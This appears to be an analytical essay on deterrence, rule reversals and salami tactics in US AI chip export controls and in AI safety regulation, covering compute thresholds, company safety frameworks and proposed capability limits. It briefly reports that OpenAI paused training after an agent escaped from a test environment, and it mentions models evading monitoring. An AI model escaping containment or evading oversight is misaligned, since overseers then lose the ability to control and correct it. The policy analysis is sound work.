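Nvidia's disclosures show the cost of the restriction unusually clearly. The company warned investors on April 15 that it might lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments, and its shares fell by about 7% the next day, though the wider market also fell. The eventual charge was $4.5 billion. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the restriction, and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

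In mid-July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences, and its shares rose by about 4%. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. At the end of that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation to implement the arrangement.

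On December 8, 2025, Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. In January 2026 the government began reviewing H200 applications individually, subject to security conditions, and collected its share through a 25% tariff on chips passing through the United States on their way to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that ten Chinese companies received approval, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

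Bessent's remark is strong evidence that the H20 restriction had become a bargaining chip by July, though not that officials intended it as one in April. The H200 decision looks more like a change of policy. It followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Some officials had also come to think that selling older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The government still refused to let Nvidia sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

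Neither decision implied that BIS or the courts would be lenient with smugglers. On the day of Trump's H200 announcement, the Justice Department publicised a case against a network that had illegally exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. A deterrer can change a rule without weakening its other threats by still punishing those who broke the old one. If prosecutors had dropped the case because the H200 would soon be legal to sell under licence, other smugglers might have learned to wait for the next change in the rules.

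### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule is the clearest example of a change in policy. The Biden administration issued it in its last days, in January 2025, to set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. The rule also covered the weights of some AI models. It took effect at once, but firms did not have to comply with its licensing requirements until May 15, 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

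Two days before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The industry and several allied governments had protested, and a new president was in office. The same day, BIS warned firms that it would presume certain Huawei AI chips had been made in violation of American export controls, so it was not abandoning export controls in general.

The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule gave firms some evidence about how long rules last, but almost none about how willing BIS was to punish violations, because nobody had yet had a chance to commit one. Suppose preparing for a new rule costs a firm $20 million if it starts early and $25 million if it waits until just before the deadline. The firm expects to save money by waiting if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the government will withdraw the rule first. A firm that prepared early for the Diffusion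 Rule, and saw its competitors avoid the expense, might well put that chance above 20% next time.

The government also took 18 months, until November 2026, to formally rescind most of the Diffusion Rule. Until then, firms were unsure whether parts of the rule that had restated older guidance were still valid, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A promise not to enforce a rule is weaker than a repeal, because the next official can withdraw the promise without formal rulemaking. For that reason, cautious firms may have kept following parts of the rule while bolder competitors ignored it.

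### The remote-access rule

The regulation that rescinded the Diffusion Rule also introduced strict new controls. Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but they had been able to rent them from data centres in other countries. The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, although qualifying American companies operating there are exempt.

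Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", a threat of compellence rather than deterrence.

The rule also makes what Morrison Foerster describes as significant but contestable assertions about the legal status of existing data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators had thought the controls did not cover renting out this access. If the government decides that some of it was never lawful, a firm that thought it was complying will be in the same position as one that knowingly broke the rules.

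It is also unclear whose resolve the rule reveals. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Renshon and colleagues found that reputations attach mainly to whoever has the most influence over the decision. To predict how long the rule will last, firms should therefore pay more attention to the White House and the Treasury than to BIS's record, although BIS will still have to enforce it.

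The timing gives firms another reason to doubt that the rule will last. The government had been preparing it for some time, but released it within days of Huang's resignation on November 12. Huang had admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities were investigating over chips that may have reached China. (Megaspeed denies diverting any.) *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. If the scandal was the main reason for the rule, the government might relax it once public attention moves on.

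In the following two weeks, firms saw signs of both leniency and enforcement. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23 after Trump pressed for his return. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) reports that Trump offered to pardon Huang if necessary, but said that he did not expect a pardon to be needed and that the government had found no evidence of unlawful conduct. In the same week, the government blacklisted Megaspeed. Occhino (2026), in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*, adds that Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, a gift that the Senate's Democratic leader linked to the president's handling of the affair. Nobody has shown that the money influenced Trump, but other firms may suspect that it did, and that suspicion is enough to make them think well-connected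 companies can obtain relief.

### What firms did

Most of the firms in the news acted on the new export control without waiting to see whether it would survive, which suggests that earlier reversals had not taught them to ignore new controls. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, describes sellers of Nvidia chips refusing to supply cloud companies that rented any computing power from them to Chinese customers, although the rule allows a certain amount without a licence. Within a week or so of the rule taking effect, thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips were up for sale, many meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. Rental prices for the B300 had fallen by about 7% in a month.

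*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, collected similar reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro had told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order, and that banks had suspended loans for related projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the firm counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule.

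These reactions are evidence that firms took the threat seriously, but not that they expected the rule to last. A bank loses little by delaying a loan for three months and could lose a great deal by financing a data centre that can't get chips. Similarly, a seller with plenty of other customers loses little by pausing shipments, so it might stop for now even if it saw only a 30% chance of strict enforcement. Waiting to comply made sense before the Diffusion Rule's deadline because it saved money and broke no law, whereas a seller that kept shipping in late November 2026 risked an immediate violation.

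Some of the caution also began before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 9 that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to do at least 51% of their business with customers outside China. Nvidia may have known the rule was coming. It may also have been responding to Congress, where a senator had promised an investigation two days earlier.

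Nvidia then gave up sales that the government had explicitly permitted. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. She said it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. The same day, the board set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. The company's trade compliance and national security teams now report directly to the committee, which will hire independent experts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia's board sets up an export control committee after Huang's exit*).

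Kress gave no reason for the halt, but Chinese import restrictions would explain it more simply than a loss of trust in American licences. Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large imports. China had also discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed sales to resume. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, roughly 1% of what it had sold in the quarter when the restriction began.

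Chinese buyers also watched the reversals, and they may have learned more from them than American sellers did. A company that builds its data centres around the H200 needs a supply for years, and Washington had already stopped sales of the H20 once without notice. Beijing has a policy of reducing dependence on American technology, so it is hard to tell whether the companies would have hesitated to buy without official pressure. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in 2026, so demand had not disappeared.

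Smuggling seems at first to be the best evidence that firms don't fear punishment. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, have ended up in China. Part of their case is that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made, so Taiwanese goods that pass through Malaysia count as trade between the two only in China's figures.

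Some of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell. But those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged between $350,000 and $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. The figures are good evidence of widespread evasion, but they don't show whether reversals encouraged it, because tighter controls also raise the profits from smuggling. Downing reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s, and at that price some people would take the risk even if they thought BIS was very determined.

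| What happened | Belief it suggests | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers refused cloud companies with any Chinese customers | The government will enforce the rule | Refusing is simpler than checking how much each customer rents |
| Banks suspended loans | The rule may last long enough to ruin a project | Banks were waiting for the details |
| Nvidia left China out of its forecast | American permission is unreliable | China was blocking imports |
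| Smugglers kept shipping chips | Punishment is unlikely | Profits are large enough to justify a high risk |
| Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% on November 23, 2026 | None about export controls | Investors welcomed Huang's return |

In every row, the belief is inferred from conduct. Filings are closer to direct statements of belief, but companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to list every risk without saying how likely it is. Contracts might reveal more. If cloud companies began paying extra for the right to cancel when export rules change, the amount would show roughly how long they expected the rules to last.

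### Firms that complied and lost anyway

All the explanations of a reversal concern what happens to a firm that breaks a rule, but firms also care about what happens if they comply. Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a threat contains an implied promise not to punish a target that complies. A target that doubts this promise has less reason to comply, even if it believes the threat. Their argument is mainly about states that fear further demands, but it also applies to a firm that fears further restrictions.

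Nvidia built the H20 chip to satisfy the export rules, and the government then stopped it from selling the chip. The July reversal restored some of what Nvidia had lost, but Nvidia had to pay 15% of the revenue for permission to make sales it had been free to make in March.

How much this weakens deterrence depends on whether violators escape the new restriction. Suppose that the developer with $10 million to gain sees a 30% chance of losing $40 million if it breaks the rule. It also fears that the government might impose an equally expensive restriction on everyone, after which a penalty would cost it nothing more. Compliance now protects the developer only if the general restriction never comes. If w is the chance of that restriction, the developer complies when

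0.3 × (1 − w) × 40 > 10

which means that w must be below one in six. With a 10% chance, it still complies. With a 20% chance, it breaks the rule, although its opinion of the regulator's resolve is the same as before.

A restriction on lawful products can also make unlawful ones more tempting. A distributor might earn $6 million selling permitted chips, or $14 million smuggling forbidden ones instead. Smuggling would gain it an extra $8 million, less than the expected penalty of $12 million, so it sells the permitted chips. If the government bans those as well, the distributor has no lawful sales to give up. Smuggling then gains it the full $14 million, which exceeds the expected penalty, so it is no longer deterred.

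A government can't promise never to tighten its rules, because chips improve and buyers find ways around old limits. But it can make the change less costly for firms that relied on the old rules. The Diffusion Rule exempted chips that left before the compliance date if they arrived within about a month, and the remote-access rule has a similar exemption for some shipments already in transit. The H20 restriction had no such exemption. These exemptions let some chips reach China that the government would rather have stopped, but they also preserve firms' reason to follow the next rule.

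The February deadline will test the government's assurances to data centres that rented chips to Chinese companies. To apply for a licence, an operator has to tell BIS what it has been doing, while the government claims that some past arrangements may have been unlawful. Other operators will have a reason to apply if BIS gives clear answers to those that come forward and restricts those that stay silent. But if it uses the applications to build cases against the applicants, operators elsewhere will probably keep quiet when the next rule comes out.

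## Small steps across a line by many developers

An operator that rents Chinese customers slightly more computing power than the remote-access rule allows has broken the rule, but BIS has more important cases for its agents to pursue. A challenger using salami tactics takes advantage of this by gaining ground in steps that are each too small to be worth punishing but are significant together.

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling illustrates small steps across a line with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades about without going deeper. Soon its parents are calling to it not to swim out of sight. He thought most commitments could be eroded this way because nobody can define one in every detail. No government starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers stray over its border. A challenger can therefore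 stop a convoy, for example, and call it a mistake if the other side objects. If nobody objects, it does the same again and treats the first time as a precedent.

Calling a bluff forces the deterrer either to punish or to back down visibly. Salami tactics don't force that choice, so they work even against a deterrer that isn't bluffing. A fait accompli is a change, large or small, that one side makes without the other's consent, leaving the other to accept the result or try to reverse it. *Salami Tactics* (2021) treats salami tactics as faits accomplis that can snowball into further gains, unlike isolated land grabs such as Armenia's pursuit of Nagorno-Karabakh. A developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights carries out a fait accompli in one move, while one that trims its safety tests a little with each release is using salami tactics.

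In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), the political scientist Dan Altman collected data on every seizure of territory by fait accompli since 1918. He found that states gained land this way far more often than by threatening another state until it gave the land up. Two-thirds of the seizures were in grey areas, such as islands between two countries or places with an ambiguous border. That share alone could just reflect how much of the land within easy reach was grey, but Altman also found that grey areas made it easier to gain land without provoking a war.

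His later data cover 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Dartmouth's Dickey Center reports that large conquests have become rarer while small seizures have continued, and that many wars since 1945 began with a fait accompli by a state that had misjudged the response. Schelling similarly observed that in Cuba the Soviet Union got away with small steps for a long time before going too far. Small steps are therefore risky for the challenger too, since it can't tell exactly how much the deterrer will tolerate.

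### Why no single step is worth punishing

Suppose that punishing a developer costs a regulator 10, and that each small step over a line does harm of 2. Punishing any one step would cost more than the harm it would prevent or undo, so the regulator lets each step pass. If eight developers each take three steps, the total harm is 8 × 3 × 2 = 48, even though none of the regulator's decisions looked wrong at the time.

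The accounting rule gives a different answer if the regulator looks ahead. Punishing the first step is worthwhile if it prevents more than four others, because preventing four only breaks even (2 + (4 × 2) = 10). At that point 23 steps are still to come, so the regulator needs to prevent only five of them. By the twentieth step only four remain and the regulator can at best break even, so if it waits for the problem to become serious, it may no longer have a reason to act.

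Looking ahead helps the regulator only if punishing one step deters others, and it may not, because small steps are easy to tell apart. A developer that shortened its tests may learn little from seeing another fined for deleting its records too early. If each punishment stopped only the step being punished, the regulator would have to spend 240 to prevent harm of 48, and would do better to tolerate the harm.

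Ignoring small steps also does less damage to a regulator's reputation, at least at first. Suppose a tough regulator ignores 95% of them, because it too has limited staff, and a timid one ignores them all. A developer that starts out 50% sure the regulator is tough is still 49% sure after one ignored step and 46% sure after three, but only 23% sure after 24. One developer might need years to take 24 steps, but eight developers can take them in a year if each releases three models.

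### How a rival's last step becomes normal

Several developers can also move the line further than one could. Suppose a law requires "adequate" safety testing in an industry where the usual test lasts 60 days. A single developer that cut two days from each of its next three releases would end up testing for 54 days. If eight developers released models in turn, and each tested for two days less than the one before, the eighth would test for 44 days.

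| Release | Developer | Days of testing | Cut since the last rival's release | Cut since the developer's own last release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 58 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | H | 44 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | A | 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 17 | A | 26 | 2 | 16 |
| 24 | H | 12 | 2 | 16 |

After 24 releases the test lasts 12 days. Each developer can truthfully claim that it tested for almost as long as its nearest rival, even though it has cut its own testing by 16 days with every release after its first. A regulator that compares each release with the last one on the market will see only two-day cuts, but it will see the larger cuts sooner if it compares each developer with its own record.

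The regulator would also find it hard to decide whom to punish. Developer A went first, but it tested for 58 days, which hardly anyone would call a violation. H went furthest, but only two days further than G. Whichever developer the regulator picks can say that it has been singled out for common practice, much as OpenAI did when California sued it. The tie-breaking rule of punishing whoever offended first works when the line is clear, but it is of little use here.

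Developers can drift this way without planning to. Each may just be trying not to lose customers to a rival that tests for less time, and may believe that two days make no difference. The drift is therefore more likely than if it required a strategy, but for the same reason developers might welcome a rule that stopped all of them at once.

### Chips designed to the limit

Export controls state their limits in numbers, so chip designers do not need to exploit ambiguity. In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that met or exceeded both of two limits, 4,800 for processing and 600 gigabytes a second for the links between chips. The processing measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met or exceeded both limits, so the company made versions for China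 with slower links.

| Chip | Processing (TPP) | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 |
| H800, for China | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 |
| H20, for China | about 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 |

The H800's processing performance was more than three times the threshold for restriction, but Nvidia could sell it because its links were slow. A year later BIS dropped the test of link speed and set stricter limits on processing, including one that started at 2,400 for most large chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was about 1% below that figure. It had fast links, and its memory was faster than the H100's, which helps with running a finished model. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 but later reversed that decision.

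These chips were legal, so Nvidia did not cross the line BIS had drawn. It was using salami tactics if the rule's aim was to keep powerful AI chips from China, since each design restored some of the access BIS had meant to cut off. But if the aim was to stop sales of chips above a stated limit, Nvidia did what the government had asked. AMD and Intel also designed chips for China, so a firm that held back out of respect for the rule's purpose would mostly have lost sales to the others.

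The revisions had some effect, since the H20 had only about 15% of the H800's processing performance, which matters a great deal for training. But BIS took a year to respond to the first designs and another 18 months to respond to the H20, and Nvidia sold chips in the meantime.

### Adding up data centres

The November 2026 remote-access rule limits total computing power instead of the power of individual chips. A data centre can provide Chinese companies with up to 12,000,000 units of TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s, before the rule requires a licence. If each building were counted separately, an operator could stay below the limit by putting 700 H100s in each of ten buildings. The rule therefore adds together "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. If the ten buildings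 were linked, their total would be about nine times the limit.

Two further clauses deal with gradual change. An operator that bought chips for other customers and later turns them over to Chinese customers is covered once it passes the limit, even if it was not the original buyer. The rule also has no exemption for small amounts of American content, so firms cannot escape it by putting a few American chips in a foreign-made server.

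Operators will look for the limits of what counts as "linked". Morrison Foerster advises those with several sites to assess whether BIS might count the sites together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The rule also counts by data centre. As the law firm describes it, the rule does not obviously add up what one Chinese developer rents from ten unconnected operators, at 700 chips each. Such a developer could run many copies of a finished model this way. Training one large model would be harder, because the developer would have to connect the sites, which might then count as linked.

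Sellers that have kept well away from the limit may move closer once they know how BIS counts. Firms can also ask BIS for a different limit, since it is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as the main topics for comment.

### Computing power as a measure of danger

Laws on AI models also use numerical limits. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 2 × 10^25 for later stages would therefore cross California's line, although neither amount would do so alone.

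That protects the law against a developer that splits up its training, but not against better methods that need less computation. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10^26 operations, often far fewer. The remark appears in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心. Some of the most capable models may therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, though the lower European threshold would still cover many of them.

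A fixed limit on computing power becomes looser every year, even if every developer obeys it and none intends to weaken it. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that progress came from making models larger in pretraining, the first stage of training, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as giving a model longer to reason before it answers.

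### Safety frameworks that follow rivals

Developers also draw lines for themselves in their safety frameworks. Some frameworks let a company loosen its safeguards if a rival has already released a comparable model without them. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Before using it, the company must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

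The reasoning is sound for one company at a time, because holding back a dangerous ability that is already available elsewhere prevents little harm and loses the company customers. But if every developer has the same clause, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's last condition limits how far the standard can fall. If careful developers have safeguards worth 9 or 10 on some scale and the laxest has safeguards worth 4, the others may fall almost to 4 but no lower, unless the laxest falls further. A clause that only required a company to be roughly level with its rivals would not set this limit, since each could settle slightly below the last, as in the testing example.

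Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026. It had earlier committed to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its rivals did, and the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that commitment. The company argued that stopping while others continued could leave the least careful developers in the lead. That may be true, but every developer in the testing example could make the same argument.

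Companies sometimes hold back without waiting for rivals. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a test environment, and says the pause set it back competitively. SB 53 makes it easier to notice when a large developer loosens its framework, because the developer must publish any materially changed version and its reasons within 30 days. A regulator could use these notices to compare each framework with its first version as well as with other companies' frameworks.

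### A shared limit on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would evolve, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

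*Perplexity and Intelligence* suggested perplexity as a yardstick, following Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers often give the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss. Under a shared limit, no laboratory would go below a set level of loss until it could monitor and understand its models well enough.

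This measure avoids the problem that McCandlish's remark exposes, because a more efficient method that produces a better predictor lowers the loss even if it uses no more computing power. For this reason, a commentator from the evaluator METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thought it much better than computing power alone, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

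Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes them in detail.

Loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks a laboratory could game the measure with almost no effort, by changing its training in ways that made the loss look worse without making the model less capable.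 A limit on pretraining would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended.

This resembles what happened with chips. When BIS limited link speed and processing together, Nvidia slowed the links, and when BIS limited processing, Nvidia kept the memory fast. Laboratories under a limit on loss would presumably work on whatever the limit left out. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and laboratories that could improve in no other way might improve faster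 than these models did.

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A laboratory would find it harder to stay under four limits than under one. But more measures also mean more disagreement about whether anyone has crossed a line, and salami tactics depend on such disagreement.

The proposal's omissions are a bigger problem than its yardstick. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it, so there is as yet no deterrer. A limit that moves only when someone meets a condition still constrains everyone until then, so Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, goes too far in dismissing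 the evolving limits as a fancy way of saying there are none. But if each laboratory judges for itself whether it has met the condition, the first to declare success gives the rest a reason to do the same.

### Remedies

A bright line is the obvious remedy for vagueness. "At least 60 days of testing" would have stopped developer A at its first release, and a ban on publishing certain weights is clearer still, because weights are either published or not. But everyone then knows how close they can go. Altman's data on grey areas support clear lines, but according to slides on his research published by the consultancy NSI (2018), a clear declaration is "no panacea". The slides recommend tripwires, like the troops in West Berlin, which make a response hard to avoid once someone crosses. For AI, a tripwire might be a licence that lapses automatically if a test report does not arrive. Setting up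 a tripwire can itself be a provocation, according to the slides, and a company might well see an automatic suspension that way.

Cumulative accounting means judging the total. If the regulator waits for a developer's third step and can then make it undo all three, it recovers 6 instead of 2. That is still less than the cost of 10, but the case is now worthwhile if it prevents more than two further steps by others, instead of more than four. Only the industry's total of 48 clearly justifies action. But if the regulator limited the industry's total by tolerating five steps and punishing the sixth, the eight developers would race to take one of the first five.

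Changing the rule for everyone avoids the race. Eight separate cases would cost the regulator 80, more than the harm. If one order requiring all eight developers to return to 60 days cost 15, it would be worth issuing, and nobody would have to decide who went first. BIS did this in 2023, when a single revision stopped sales of both the A800 and the H800. The drawback is that firms that kept to the old line lose along with those that pushed against it, so firms have less assurance that complying will protect them.

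Small automatic penalties work because they cost the regulator little to impose. If a fine costs the regulator 0.5, every step that does harm of 2 is worth punishing, even if nobody else hears about it. The fine also has to exceed what the developer gains from the step, or the developer will pay it and take the step anyway. Such fines suit breaches that an official can easily verify, like a late report, but are of little use when someone has to judge whether a test was adequate.

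Schelling suggested that a deterrer that cannot respond to every small step may benefit from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, much as someone who can't afford a reliable tripwire might set a few booby traps. A regulator could not lawfully punish firms at random, but it could choose at random which small breaches to investigate fully. If it investigated one in eight, at a cost of 10 each, even all 24 steps would lead to only three cases and a total cost of 30. A developer that gained 1 from each step would hold back if the penalty were more than 8. The regulator would penalize only real breaches, so firms that complied would have nothing to fear from the random selection.

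The deterrer can also apply pressure in small steps. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy, which France wanted to annex as a "minor frontier adjustment". Schelling reports that President Truman got them to withdraw by stopping supplies to the French army rather than attacking an ally. A government that buys AI services could similarly delay new contracts with a developer until the developer restored its tests. This would have little effect on a developer that sold nothing to the government.

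Fixed review dates help keep one step from becoming the precedent for the next. If the standard stays at 60 days until a review in January, a developer can't defend a 44-day test in June by pointing to a rival's 46-day test. SB 53 does something similar by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. A year between reviews may be too long when open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. A review can also formalize the drift toward shorter tests if officials begin by asking what developers currently do.

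### When a line ought to move

All these remedies make lines harder to move, which is a drawback when a line should move. California's threshold of 10^26 operations may already miss models that the legislature would have wanted to cover. If the government had been unable to revise its rule, the H800 would have stayed on sale in China. Rigid limits can also be too strict. If automated tools can now find in 12 days every fault that used to take 60 days to find, the developers in the testing example have only saved time, and a regulator that forced them back to 60 days would delay useful products without making them safer.

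The direction of a change is some evidence of whether it reflects learning. People who learn from experience should sometimes tighten a rule and sometimes loosen it, as BIS has done with chips. If a company's framework changes six times and becomes looser each time, drift is a more likely explanation than learning, although the first version may simply have been too strict. The order of events is better evidence. Outsiders can check each stage when a company announces what findings would justify a shorter test, obtains them, and then shortens the test. If the company shortens the test first and explains why after a rival's release, they have much less reason to believe the explanation.

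A regulator can also base the rule on the result it wants. For example, inspectors could secretly plant faults in a model and require the developer to find at least 95% of them. The developer could then test for 12 days if that were enough, and the results would show if it were not, however many rivals had also tested for 12 days. Developers would eventually learn to recognise the planted faults, so the inspectors would have to keep inventing new ones.
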